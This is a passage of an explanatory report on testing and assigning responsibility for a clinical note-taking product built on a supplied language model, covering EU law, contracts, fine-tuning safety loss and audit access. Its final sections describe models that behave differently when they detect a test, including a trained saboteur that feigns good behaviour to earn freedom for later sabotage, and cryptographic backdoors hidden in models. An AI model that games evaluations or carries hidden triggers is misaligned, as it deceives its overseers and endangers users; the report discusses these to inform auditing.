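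Larkfield would be far below that threshold. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights doesn't change their number, so Larkfield only needs to compare the amounts of text, measured in tokens (word fragments). If each note has about 1,000 tokens and the training goes through them three times, the total is 300 million tokens. If the supplier trained the original 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, Larkfield would have used one fifty-thousandth of the original computing. It would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

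A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it must use a fallback threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so Larkfield would cross the lower fallback threshold at about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. The threshold is thus more than 60 times stricter for Larkfield because its supplier did not disclose the figure, though Larkfield is still below it by a factor of more than 250.

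A company that crosses the threshold need only document its own modification and the data it used, unless the original was a model with systemic risk. In that case the modified model falls into the same class, and the company must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

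Some suppliers of closed models let customers fine-tune through the endpoint. The customer sends examples, and the supplier runs the training and keeps the new weights. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model, so Larkfield might not count as the modifier.

Fine-tuning therefore probably changes little about Larkfield's formal legal role. Larkfield remains the provider of the system and does not become the provider of a model. In practice, however, it has altered the model, whose faults it could previously attribute to the supplier. If the fine-tuned model omits allergies more often than the original, the supplier can reasonably reply that its documents described the original weights.

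### Compensation for people who are harmed

The AI Act regulates companies, and a patient who wants compensation will mostly rely on other laws. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and the version adopted then covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. Injured people don't have to prove that anyone was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases.

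Both Larkfield, as manufacturer of the finished product, and the supplier, as manufacturer of a component, could be liable to the patient. The supplier would be liable only if its component was itself defective, which may be hard to establish when the retrieval program, the instructions and the model all contributed to the omission. Neither company can use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient, but they can agree on how to divide the cost. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that when courts judge whether a product was defective, they must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release. Foreseeable use here includes a tired doctor signing a draft without reading every line.

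Courts elsewhere have faced similar questions under older law. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent, but it did not find the company liable. The two cases suggest that the organisation facing the public cannot easily blame the software, and that the software's vendor may also face claims.

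### Banks that buy models

Bank supervisors were dealing with purchased models before AI regulators existed. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. At the time these were mostly statistical formulas for things like credit losses. The agencies expected a bank to validate a vendor's model even when the vendor would not reveal how it worked. They expected the bank to ask for the vendor's test results, check how the model performed on the bank's own customers, and plan for the vendor ending support.

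Much of this would be sensible for a bank that rents a language model. But the guidance predates such models by a decade, and a bank should not assume that the 2011 text is still in force or that current guidance covers generative AI.

In the UK, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named people at financial firms answerable to the regulator for their part of the business. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* quotes a concern from the Mills Review, a 2026 review by the Financial Conduct Authority, that this may not work well when AI makes decisions, because the regulator may not be able to identify a person responsible for the outcomes. If a bank's externally supplied model starts refusing good loan applicants after an update, the regulator can still find the named manager, but it is less clear what that manager could have done about the problem.

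### What a contract can add

A contract can give a buyer information and remedies that the law doesn't, and four kinds of clause are especially relevant to a supplied model. An audit right lets the buyer, or an assessor it appoints, inspect the seller's controls and records. A notice clause requires the seller to announce changes in advance. An incident clause requires the seller to report failures and security breaches within a set time. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses, such as those from a lawsuit over the model's output.

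Incident clauses matter because the AI Act does little to ensure that buyers hear about incidents. Suppliers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but the Commission's summary of that duty does not mention customers. If another company's assistant starts leaving out allergies after an update to the same model, Larkfield may hear about it only if its own contract requires notice.

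A clinic that buys from Larkfield would like all four clauses to cover the model as well as Larkfield's own software, but often they don't. Loeb & Loeb's *Key Considerations for Multi-Vendor AI Solutions*, a law firm's note for buyers, explains that customers are used to a single vendor that takes responsibility for everything it delivers. When that vendor has built on somebody else's model, customers' audit rights frequently cover only the vendor. The vendor may promise that its own tool complies with the law but not that the model does, and it may disclaim errors in the model's output. The firm advises customers to ask the vendor to make good-faith efforts to enforce whatever audit rights it has, or at least to pass on the reports that model suppliers make available.

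Vendors are reluctant to accept responsibility for faults because of the terms they can get from their own suppliers. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, summarises the argument that sellers of AI agents make to customers. The sellers say they buy access to a model on standard terms that they have no realistic chance of negotiating. They say they cannot tell when the supplier will adjust, restrict or retire the model, and often learn of a change at the same time as everyone else. They also say they cannot test every possible result.

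Some invented figures show why Larkfield would hesitate. Suppose a clinic pays a patient €200,000 after an omission, and Larkfield has promised to cover such losses. If the supplier's standard terms limit its liability to a year's fees, and Larkfield paid €30,000 last year, Larkfield must cover at least €170,000 itself. If the terms exclude liability for errors in output, Larkfield must cover the whole amount. The clinic generally cannot claim against the supplier under Larkfield's contract, because only the parties to a contract can usually enforce it. The clinic could try to negotiate direct rights against the supplier. The Mondaq article recommends this for important deployments, but accepts that model suppliers will not always agree to individual terms.

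### Whether the seller should carry the risk

The Mondaq article takes the customer's side, arguing mainly that sellers have always answered for the subcontractors they choose. Larkfield, not the clinic, picked the model, designed the product around it and has a contract with the supplier, and Larkfield charges the clinic for the combined service. Larkfield can also compare models, buy insurance and raise its price to reflect the risk.

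The article supports this with the history of cloud computing. When software companies first moved their products onto rented servers, some argued that a failure at the cloud company was like a power cut and not their fault. They tried to exclude such failures from their service guarantees, or to limit compensation to whatever they recovered from the cloud company. Customers resisted, and over time the software companies managed the risk with backup systems, recovery plans, insurance and higher prices. They became willing to make promises about the service even when the cloud company didn't make matching promises to them.

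Sellers have a decent reply, which the article largely concedes. Cloud failures mostly concerned availability and security, and engineers could reduce those risks by adding a second data centre or better encryption. But a change in a model can affect what the product does while everything stays online. Larkfield could keep a second model ready, but it would have its own faults, and nobody can guarantee that either model will never omit an allergy. A small company that gave such a guarantee might go bankrupt on the first serious claim, and the guarantee would then be of little use to the clinic.

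The article proposes narrower promises. A seller controls what data it sends to the model, what an AI agent may do and what records it keeps, so it can reasonably make commitments about those things. For the model's behaviour, it could promise to follow an agreed workflow and meet agreed measures. It could also promise to notify the customer promptly of model changes, explain their likely effect and test a replacement. The customer could suspend the affected function until it had approved the change, and could end the contract with a refund if the product no longer met the agreed criteria.

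That seems about right for Larkfield. It can't promise complete notes, but it could promise that no more than a stated share of test notes will omit a recorded allergy, that it will repeat the test after every change it learns of, and that it will show the clinic the results. Larkfield would then bear the risk of failing to check for omissions, which it can control. Someone still has to bear the damage from the omissions that remain, and if the contract leaves that to the clinic, it should say so plainly.

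### Duties without the information to meet them

All these rules and contracts share a difficulty. The legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, cited in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that accountability is coherent only when the responsible party has both knowledge and control. In a supply chain, the party closest to the harm often lacks much of both, because of what the previous section called the accountability horizon. The paper would keep the regulated user as the party primarily responsible, but bring the companies upstream within the scope of regulation too. (Microsoft, which sells access to models, helped to fund the research, though this conclusion hardly suits a supplier.)

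In some of the cases above, the responsible party could have avoided the problem. A hospital that turns an office chatbot into a triage system, against the seller's clear instructions, will have a provider's full duties and no right to the seller's documents, but it could have read the terms and bought something else. So could a company that sells a product in the EU using a model whose supplier has ruled out such use. The fallback threshold for fine-tuning penalises a company for information its supplier hasn't disclosed, but hardly any company will come near that threshold.

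The position of a company that has done everything properly is harder to justify. Larkfield may read the documents it receives, test its product and still miss a fault that the supplier knows about. Article 25 will require the two companies to agree on what information Larkfield needs, but it sets no default terms if they can't. The AI Office may publish model clauses, but they will be voluntary. A large supplier could therefore offer a standard agreement that promises little information and refuse to change it.

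Lawyers disagree about how much the missing information should excuse. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. Blycha and colleagues argue that negligence law requires a person to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. In their view, AI's unpredictability is itself a foreseeable risk, and a company that deploys AI must take precautions. For Larkfield's product, Blycha and colleagues have the better argument. Anyone who sells a summarising tool to doctors should expect it to omit something important now and then. The seller can add a check of each draft against the allergy list without knowing anything about the model's training. Selbst's point is stronger for a fault that nobody would think to test for, such as a model that becomes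 less careful when a record mentions a particular drug company.

Larkfield does have one way to put pressure on a supplier that withholds required information. *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a route that the European Commission opened in July 2026. A company that builds a system on a general-purpose model can complain that the supplier has broken its duties under the Act, including the duty to inform. The company must give its name, explain its reasons and provide enough information for the Commission to assess the claim. The Commission says it will handle complaints confidentially, but it does not promise a decision by any date or say that the company will receive the missing documents. Larkfield would also have to show that the supplier left out something the Act required, which is difficult without knowing what the supplier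 knew.

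## Testing and correcting a product built on a supplied model

Before Larkfield promises a clinic anything about omitted allergies, it has to test its notes and know what to change if they start to fail. The supplier has already tested the model, so Larkfield will want to know how much of that testing it can reuse.

### What carries over from the supplier's tests

*The Illusion of Evaluation*, a position paper by three Microsoft employees, gives an omitted negation as an example of a serious error that fluent text can hide. Suppose a doctor says during a consultation that the patient has no history of heart failure, but the saved record reads "history of heart failure". The note would look like any other, and the next doctor might choose a drug based on it.

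Suppose also that the model's system card reports that it refused 98% of dangerous requests, did well on a public test of summarising medical articles, and rarely obeyed hostile instructions hidden in documents. To find out what these results mean for the heart failure error, Larkfield needs an argument for evidence transfer, which it can build in four steps.

The team starts by stating the decision it has to make, which is whether to sell the assistant to a clinic, and a claim that would justify selling it. The claim might be that fewer than one saved note in a thousand reverses a finding, since "the model is safe" would be too vague to test.

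Larkfield then writes down what the supplier tested, including the model version, any system message, the kind of input and the scoring method. It describes its own product alongside and marks the differences. The weights are the same if Larkfield has pinned the version, but most other things differ. The model receives a transcript of two people interrupting each other instead of a finished article. Larkfield also instructs the model to be brief, its retrieval program adds old letters, and a template divides the draft into fields before it is saved.

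The hardest step is deciding whether each difference could affect the behaviour that produced the supplier's result. A medical article nearly always makes clear whether its author is asking about a condition or ruling it out, but a conversation often doesn't, so a good score on articles is weak evidence of how the model handles consultations. The supplier also scored the model's text, and no such score can support Larkfield's claim, which is about a field that the template fills after the model has finished.

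Finally, Larkfield writes down the narrowest claim that still holds, and the changes that would require repeating the exercise, such as a new model version or a new template. The refusal result partly holds, because the model probably still tends to refuse dangerous requests, though perhaps not 98% of the time. The result on hostile instructions also partly holds, although the permissions Larkfield gives the assistant may matter more. An assistant that cannot send email can't leak a record by email, whatever instructions a letter contains. The summarising score is a reason to shortlist the model, but nothing on the card is evidence about whether the assistant will leave a "no" out of a saved record.

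*The Illusion of Evaluation* points out that a product may inherit a model's tendency, but the tendency may appear at a different rate than the supplier observed, and the supplier's conclusion that the rate is acceptable may not apply. The supplier's bad results are therefore more useful to Larkfield than the good ones. If the card reports that the model loses details in long inputs, Larkfield knows to test for that, but it should still test if the card reports that the model doesn't lose them.

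That test has to compare the saved fields with what people said in the room. The note could contain the wrong words or be in the wrong patient's record even if the assistant reports saving it and a log entry shows that the record system accepted it.

The sample also has to be large enough. If Larkfield's staff check 300 randomly chosen notes and find no reversed findings, the true rate could still be almost 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 notes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result only just rules out that rate by the usual standard. To support a claim of fewer than one in a thousand, Larkfield would need about 3,000 notes with no reversed findings. If it deliberately picks difficult consultations, it will find more faults per hour of checking, but the failure rate will not show how often clinics would see them. With either kind of sample, a single reversed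 finding is reason enough to look for a repair.

The paper proposes a detailed form for recording all this. It warns that filling in the form could become a ritual, and says nobody has yet studied whether using the form leads to better decisions. The underlying questions seem worth asking even if the form turns out to be too long.

### When parts change one another's behaviour

Evidence is harder to transfer because parts of a product can behave differently depending on what surrounds them. Neumann and Singh use "cascade" to describe how components' effects accumulate. They list five kinds of change a component can make, and Larkfield's product contains all five. The retrieval program adds information, the instructions change how the model processes it, a doctor's saved preferences adapt the result to one user, the filter removes material, and the template rearranges what is left.

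Any of these could contribute to the heart failure error. The retrieval program might supply a letter about the patient's father, who did have heart failure, or the template might list every mentioned condition under "diagnoses". A test of the whole product would show that the record is wrong but not why.

Neumann and Singh's argument is conceptual, but *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) measured one such interaction, the effect of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) on a model's safety. Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time with it, even when the retrieved documents were safe. The model often added its own knowledge despite instructions to rely on the documents. The paper also suggests that safety training may not carry over to combining information from documents.

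*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Rajan and Saravanan, 2026) later separated the possible causes more cleanly by removing the quality of the search program as a variable. It compared four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer to a harmful request, related documents without the answer, and random harmless documents. Across five open models, those that behaved well without retrieval did not always behave well with it. Harmless documents led to unsafe answers in some models but not all.

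Larkfield's doctors will rarely ask for anything dangerous, so these rates don't predict faults in its notes. But they show that a supplier's figure can be badly wrong for a product that adds only a few ordinary documents.

Problems can also arise when each company in a chain passes on information about its own part of a product. Hopkins and colleagues studied this using the example of an employer whose hiring tool relies on other firms' models, such as one that extracts text from a CV. A rejected applicant wants to know what counted against them. Explaining a decision can take hundreds or thousands of queries to each model, which is expensive when the models belong to someone else. Each firm therefore explains its own model and passes the explanation on.

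In this study, an explanation is a set of slopes, which show how much a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. The employer uses the chain rule to combine its own model's slopes with those of the upstream model. If the upstream model turns x into f(x) and the employer's model turns that into h(f(x)), the slope of the whole chain is h′(f(x)) × f′(x). Each firm estimates its slopes from a limited number of queries, so the estimates are slightly off, and multiplying them compounds the errors. If five firms in a row each overstate their slope by 10%, the combined figure is about 61% too high, because 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, but Hopkins and colleagues proved that even when the errors are random and average zero, the expected squared error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

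They then built artificial chains from small neural networks and compared the passed-along explanation with one computed from the whole chain, in 50 runs of 100 cases each. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chains grew longer and as each model drew on more upstream models. An applicant who followed the passed-along explanation would have had to change more to get a different decision.

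The experiment used tiny networks and synthetic data, and suppliers of language models don't normally send their customers slopes, so it can't show how fast information decays in a chain like Larkfield's. But it is a good reason for a team to test the assembled product where it has the resources, instead of drawing conclusions from each supplier's account of its own part.

### What fine-tuning can undo

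If Larkfield fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own notes, the supplier's safety results no longer describe the weights Larkfield is using. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that a model complied with more harmful requests after further training, even when the new examples were harmless, ordinary instructions and answers. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that others have since found the same effect in several families of open models.

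Recent tests of medical models have found widely varying rates of unsafe responses. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared general-purpose models with versions fine-tuned for medicine on high-risk medical questions. The rate of unsafe responses was 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 61.2% for a medical version called UltraMedical, and 4.8% for another medical version of the same model. The paper suggests that the training method matters as well as the data.

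*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested medical models as controllers for a robot that looks after patients. Three families of medical models (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe than their general-purpose counterparts, but UltraMedical, which had the worst result in the other study, was consistently safer. The two studies tested different tasks, answering risky questions and commanding a robot, and may have used different versions of the model. Larkfield can't rely on published results to determine whether medical fine-tuning is safe, so it has to test its own version against its own risks.

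Researchers have several explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. According to the summary in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small fraction of the weights, so further training can easily disturb it. Fine-tuning may also move the model back towards what it learned from its much larger original training data. Seth and colleagues note that the idea of a separate safety region in the weights is disputed, because one study found that changes to safety and changes to ability can't be cleanly separated.

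A team could easily miss the damage. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, found that harmful output often returned after harmless fine-tuning while image quality stayed the same or improved. If language models behave similarly, Larkfield could see its notes get better and assume the model was still safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that a reliable estimate of safety requires several rounds of fine-tuning and testing, which a small company may struggle to afford.

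None of these studies measured omissions from clinical notes. Weaker refusals would matter far more in a chatbot for patients than in Larkfield's assistant, where needless refusals are the more likely problem. Seth and colleagues' software measures both problems. It averages refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests and separately counts refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming. The second count is needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

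Seth and colleagues, who work for Lexsi Labs and are presenting their own tool, also describe four ways to restore weakened safety:

- shift the weights back towards those of a safer reference model, which takes seconds but requires suitable reference models;
- repeat the fine-tuning with a method that protects refusals, which takes hours and requires the original examples;
- train the model to forget harmful content that somebody has specified;
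- adjust the model's internal activity while it runs.

These methods mostly require access to the model's weights. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through the supplier's endpoint could perhaps add examples of proper refusals to the fine-tuning data, but would otherwise depend on the supplier.

The supplier's earlier choices can also limit what fine-tuning achieves, as Hopkins and colleagues found in their other case study. They trained image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. The background, land or water, stood in for a sensitive attribute such as sex, because it often matched the type of bird but a fair model should ignore it. They trained base models with fairness penalties of different kinds and strengths, then fine-tuned each one with further fairness penalties, producing more than 10,000 models in all.

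Hopkins and colleagues showed mathematically that fine-tuning can undo the supplier's version of fairness, but that doing so makes other goals harder to meet. In their experiments, a stronger upstream penalty left the fine-tuned models with a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The supplier's definition of fairness also affected the trade-off more than the downstream team's did. They stress that this is not an argument against fairness, since a supplier's choice to ignore fairness also has consequences. They suspect that other design choices work the same way, but they tested only this one, on small image models. If they are right, a model that its supplier trained hard to be concise might learn to write complete notes only by getting worse at something else.

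### How teams test in practice

Few teams follow a process this orderly. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 to learn what teams do. Most built products on models they accessed over a network. One, who worked on a system much like Larkfield's, said that "one word wrong can negate the rest of the entire clinical report".

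The study identifies ten practices. Four are ways to carry out an evaluation: informal trials that people judge by feel, known as vibe checks (12 participants), user feedback (17), continuing work with experts (15) and automated tests (13). Three concern design: turning vague aims into criteria, choosing measures and making improvised methods reusable. The other three are organisational: agreeing on what is being evaluated, recording what the team learns (described by only six participants) and persuading colleagues that the work deserves money.

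Some participants used public benchmarks to narrow down their choice of model, but none reported running a comprehensive set of them on the finished product. One called them "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a sensible response to unpredictable models and that researchers should help teams do them more systematically. That seems right for discovering what to look for, since a tester who reads a few drafts will quickly notice if they are too long or oddly worded. But a vibe check will miss a fault like a missing "no", because the draft still feels fine.

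The study's main finding is that 17 of the 19 participants had trouble turning test results into improvements, which the researchers call the results-actionability gap. When a tester told one team that its chatbot sounded patronising, the team believed her but didn't know whether to change the instructions, the persona or the length of the replies. Another participant's company measured how well answers matched the retrieved documents. When the participant asked whether the company would withdraw the product if the score was bad, nobody would answer. A third participant described colleagues releasing products with known faults because the test results had arrived too late.

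Large companies have some of the same difficulties. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and emailed a survey to 12,878 more. They received 332 responses, of which 182 covered work on language models. In that group, 76.6% said the burden of manual testing was a challenge, and 36.3% said the same of missing or inconsistent evaluation. Van der Maden and colleagues misreport these figures as the share of effort spent on manual testing and the share of teams with proper evaluation. Because the response rate was below 3%, the percentages are only a rough guide even to Microsoft.

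Only 29.6% had automated their tests to run on a schedule. A data scientist complained that engineers treated an evaluation like an ordinary software test, in which every case has to pass, when some failures just show the system's limits. Others could not see the faults they were supposed to fix, because privacy rules hid customers' text from developers. Larkfield will have this problem with patients' records. It can use recordings from patients who have consented, or from actors, but *The Illusion of Evaluation* warns that artificial or anonymised data may lack the features that make real cases difficult.

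Both studies rely on people's accounts of their own work and are becoming dated. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of AI agents for software engineering, notes that interview research on AI-based software predates the shift to agents, which take actions as well as produce text. Faults are presumably harder to trace in a product that chooses its own next step.

### Finding the part at fault

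Van der Maden and colleagues recommend that teams change one thing at a time, measure the effect, and record whether they kept the change. They base this on their interviews and related work rather than on an experiment, but the logic is sound.

Larkfield assembles 400 recorded consultations in which the doctor or patient rules out some condition. Twelve of the saved notes wrongly record the condition as present. Before changing anything, an engineer reads the logs to find where each "no" was lost. In two cases it was already missing from the transcript, so the fault lies in speech recognition. In three, the model's draft was correct and the template dropped the word. Larkfield can work on these five faults without changing the language model.

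In the other seven cases, the transcript was right and the draft was wrong. The cause could be the instructions, the retrieved letters, the model or some combination. Larkfield runs all 400 consultations again without the letters, and the same seven notes are wrong. When it restores the letters and deletes the instruction to be brief, only two notes are wrong. If it had made both changes at once, it might have removed the letters permanently, depriving doctors of useful information without fixing any errors by doing so.

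The drop from seven errors to two could still be luck, since a model can give different answers to the same input. Five notes changed from wrong to right, and none changed from right to wrong. If the brevity sentence made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would go the same way one time in 16. Larkfield should run both versions several more times before it believes the result.

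Changing one part at a time can also mislead. Suppose that either the brevity sentence or a long letter is enough to cause a particular error. The error will persist if Larkfield removes only one of them, so neither will appear to be a cause. To detect this, Larkfield has to test all four combinations of the two. It cannot test all the parts this way, because six parts with two settings each have 64 combinations, but it can test the pairs that seem likely to interact.

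Larkfield can test the two notes that are still wrong by sending the same inputs to a different model. If the errors disappear, the original model probably caused them, though perhaps only in combination with Larkfield's instructions. Queries alone may not reveal whether the fault is in the weights or in something the host added.

### The repairs still open to the team

Larkfield can now choose a repair that suits the fault. The table lists the main options.

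| Repair | What it can fix | What it can't fix, or may make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Drafts that are too brief, badly organised or unclear about who said what | Weaknesses that persist however Larkfield words the request; any edit may also alter notes that were fine |
| Change the retrieval | Missing or outdated records; irrelevant letters that confuse the draft | A model that overlooks information it has received |
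| Add a filter or check | Faults that a rule can recognise, such as a recorded allergy missing from the draft | Faults that nobody anticipated; a strict rule will also block good notes |
| Restrict permissions | The harm from a wrong action, such as overwriting a record | The accuracy of the draft |
| Improve human review | Errors that a doctor can notice and has time to correct | Errors that read naturally; more checking also takes up doctors' time |
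| Fine-tune the model | Consistent faults in format, style or vocabulary, if Larkfield has good examples | Rare faults with few examples; refusals and other behaviour may get worse |
| Report the fault to the supplier | Faults in the model or the hosting | Anything urgent, because the supplier decides whether and when to act |

It makes sense to begin with repairs that are quick to make and easy to reverse. Rewriting the brevity sentence takes minutes, but testing the change takes much longer. One manager at Microsoft told Nahar and colleagues that after a change of model or instructions "you have to go through everything again". Larkfield should rerun the tests for allergies and doses as well as the 400 consultations, in case longer notes have introduced new mistakes.

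Filters are more dependable than instructions because they run regardless of what the model does. In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 44.2% of respondents had set up extensive guardrails (filters and similar checks), and very few of those found them useless. But guardrails can give false confidence. One engineer counted the model's own training, the instructions and a separate filter as three layers of protection, but Nahar and colleagues regard only the filter as a real guardrail. Strict filters can also annoy people. One Microsoft team learned from a user's public complaint that its product was blocking too much.

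To catch reversed findings, Larkfield could write a check that flags any condition in the draft that appears near "no" or "denies" in the transcript. It would raise false alarms, for example when a patient says there is no doubt about the diagnosis. A judge model might draw finer distinctions, but it would make its own errors.

A false alarm does little harm if the check only draws the doctor's attention to a line. The review screen could show each flagged condition beside the sentence from the transcript that mentions it, so the doctor can compare the two without having to remember the whole consultation. Larkfield can also restrict the assistant's permissions so that it saves only drafts, and a condition enters the permanent record only when the doctor confirms it. The model would make as many mistakes as before, but fewer of them would reach the next doctor.

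Every Microsoft team that Nahar and colleagues interviewed released changes to a small group of users before everyone else. Larkfield could do this with one clinic, although that clinic's patients would bear the risk of a bad change. It would be safer to generate old and new drafts side by side for a while and let doctors use only the old ones.

Fine-tuning is a poor choice for the two remaining errors. Two examples are too few to learn from, and Larkfield would have to repeat its safety tests on the new weights. Larkfield should instead report the errors to the supplier, with the model version, the settings, the complete input with the patient's details replaced, and the number of times the error occurred in, say, 50 attempts. It should also check that the error still occurs after the details are replaced, and include the shortest input that reliably produces it. An engineer at the supplier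 can then reproduce the error without knowing Larkfield's product. Larkfield should keep its own check in place while it waits, and remove it only if the 400 consultations produce no errors without it.

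## What can be checked by queries alone and what needs deeper access

Larkfield traced most of its reversed findings using only its own logs and repeated queries. That worked because the fault was fairly common and the staff knew what a wrong note looked like. Larkfield could learn much less from the same methods about whether the model behaves differently when a record mentions one particular drug company, or whether the supplier left bad test results out of the system card.

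### Five levels of access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor needs at least query access for an informative audit. With queries, an auditor can test the system directly instead of relying on someone's description of it, and can easily repeat the tests. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access, which depends largely on the question the audit is meant to answer.

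| Access | A question it can help answer | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How often does the model make this mistake on inputs like ours? | Behaviour on inputs that nobody tries |
| Queries with token probabilities | How close did the model come to writing something else? | Why it came close |
| Fine-tuning | Can the model do more than it shows when asked? | Whether the original model would ever do it in use |
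| Weights | What happens inside the model when it makes the mistake, and does the mistake persist without the host's software? | How the supplier trained the model |
| Training records and staff | What data did the supplier use, and did it report its bad results? | Anything the supplier never recorded or is hiding |

Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Some endpoints return these probabilities with the answer. Suppose that, at the decisive point in a consultation, the model gives a 97% probability to "no history of heart failure" and 3% to "history of heart failure". A single query reveals the risk. Without the probabilities, Larkfield would have to repeat the query about 100 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error even once. (They also help a team check which model is answering, a problem for the next section.)

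Fine-tuning helps to show whether a model scored badly because it can't do a task or because it performed below its ability. If its score jumps after training on one or two correct answers, it probably had the ability already.

With the weights, Larkfield could rerun the two unexplained errors without any system message from the host, and could look at the model's internal activity as it dropped the "no". It would still need the supplier's records to find out whether the training data was full of badly written notes, and it might learn more from an engineer who remembers an abandoned test than from the weights.

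Records are most useful when there is a definite claim to compare them with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and many commitments were so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had kept them. The scores cover only the written policies, and the companies' conduct may be better or worse.

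### What 3,000 clean queries prove

Larkfield's target is about 3,000 error-free notes to support a claim of fewer than one error in a thousand. This target comes from a rule that works for any failure that either happens or doesn't.

If the true failure rate is p and the queries are independent, the chance of n queries without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. For 3,000 queries, that is about 0.1%. The 95% describes the method, in that if the true rate were above the bound, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

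A rate of 0.1% may not be low enough. If Larkfield's clinics produced 20,000 notes a day, 3,000 clean tests would still be compatible with nearly 20 reversed findings a day. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean queries. A single failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/n, so a team that wanted to allow for one would need about 4,750 queries to show a rate below 0.1%. The team should choose the number of queries before it starts, because it will mislead itself if it keeps testing until the result looks good.

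Teams can also easily overcount their independent queries. If Larkfield makes 3,000 queries by rewording 300 consultations ten times each, the bound could be as weak as 3/300, or 1%. Imperfect checking weakens the bound too. If the person or judge model reading the notes misses half of the reversed findings, 3,000 apparently clean notes support a bound of only 0.2%.

### When real inputs differ from the tests

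The bound applies to inputs drawn from the same source as the tests. Suppose the model reverses findings in 5% of consultations that go through an interpreter and never in others. If 30 of Larkfield's 3,000 test consultations involve an interpreter, there is about a 21% chance that all 3,000 notes will be correct. The true error rate for that mixture is 0.05%, so the 0.1% bound holds. But if Larkfield sells the assistant to a clinic where 40% of consultations need an interpreter, 2% of the clinic's notes will be wrong, which is 20 times the bound.

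Larkfield can fix this by testing more interpreted consultations, once somebody thinks to do so. Such tests don't help against a person who chooses the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with the secret change the model's decision. For a fee, the firm tells applicants how to alter the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

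Random testing has almost no chance of finding such a trigger. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters. If one of them were the trigger and Larkfield tried a different random string in each of 3,000 queries, the chance of finding it would be about 1 in 70 million. The 3/n bound would still be correct for ordinary patients, but a person who knew the string could make the model fail every time.

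A model can also behave differently in a test than in real use because it detects the test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that leading models can already behave differently during evaluations. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model that researchers had trained to sabotage its developer received a suspicious request. The model wrote "Is this real or a test?" in its reasoning, noted that good behaviour might earn it more freedom for sabotage later, and then refused the request. Nothing suggests that Larkfield's model drops negations only when nobody is checking, but recorded consultations sent through the live product are still less likely to look like a test than a list of trick questions.

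### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

The bank could ask the firm for more access. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, more queries would never reveal some backdoors, and that in certain simple models, even inspecting the weights would not reveal them.

Their first construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key signs messages and a public key lets anyone check signatures but not produce them. A malicious trainer adds a component to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs don't contain a valid signature, so the model answers them as before. When the signature is valid, the component replaces the model's answer with whatever the trainer wants.

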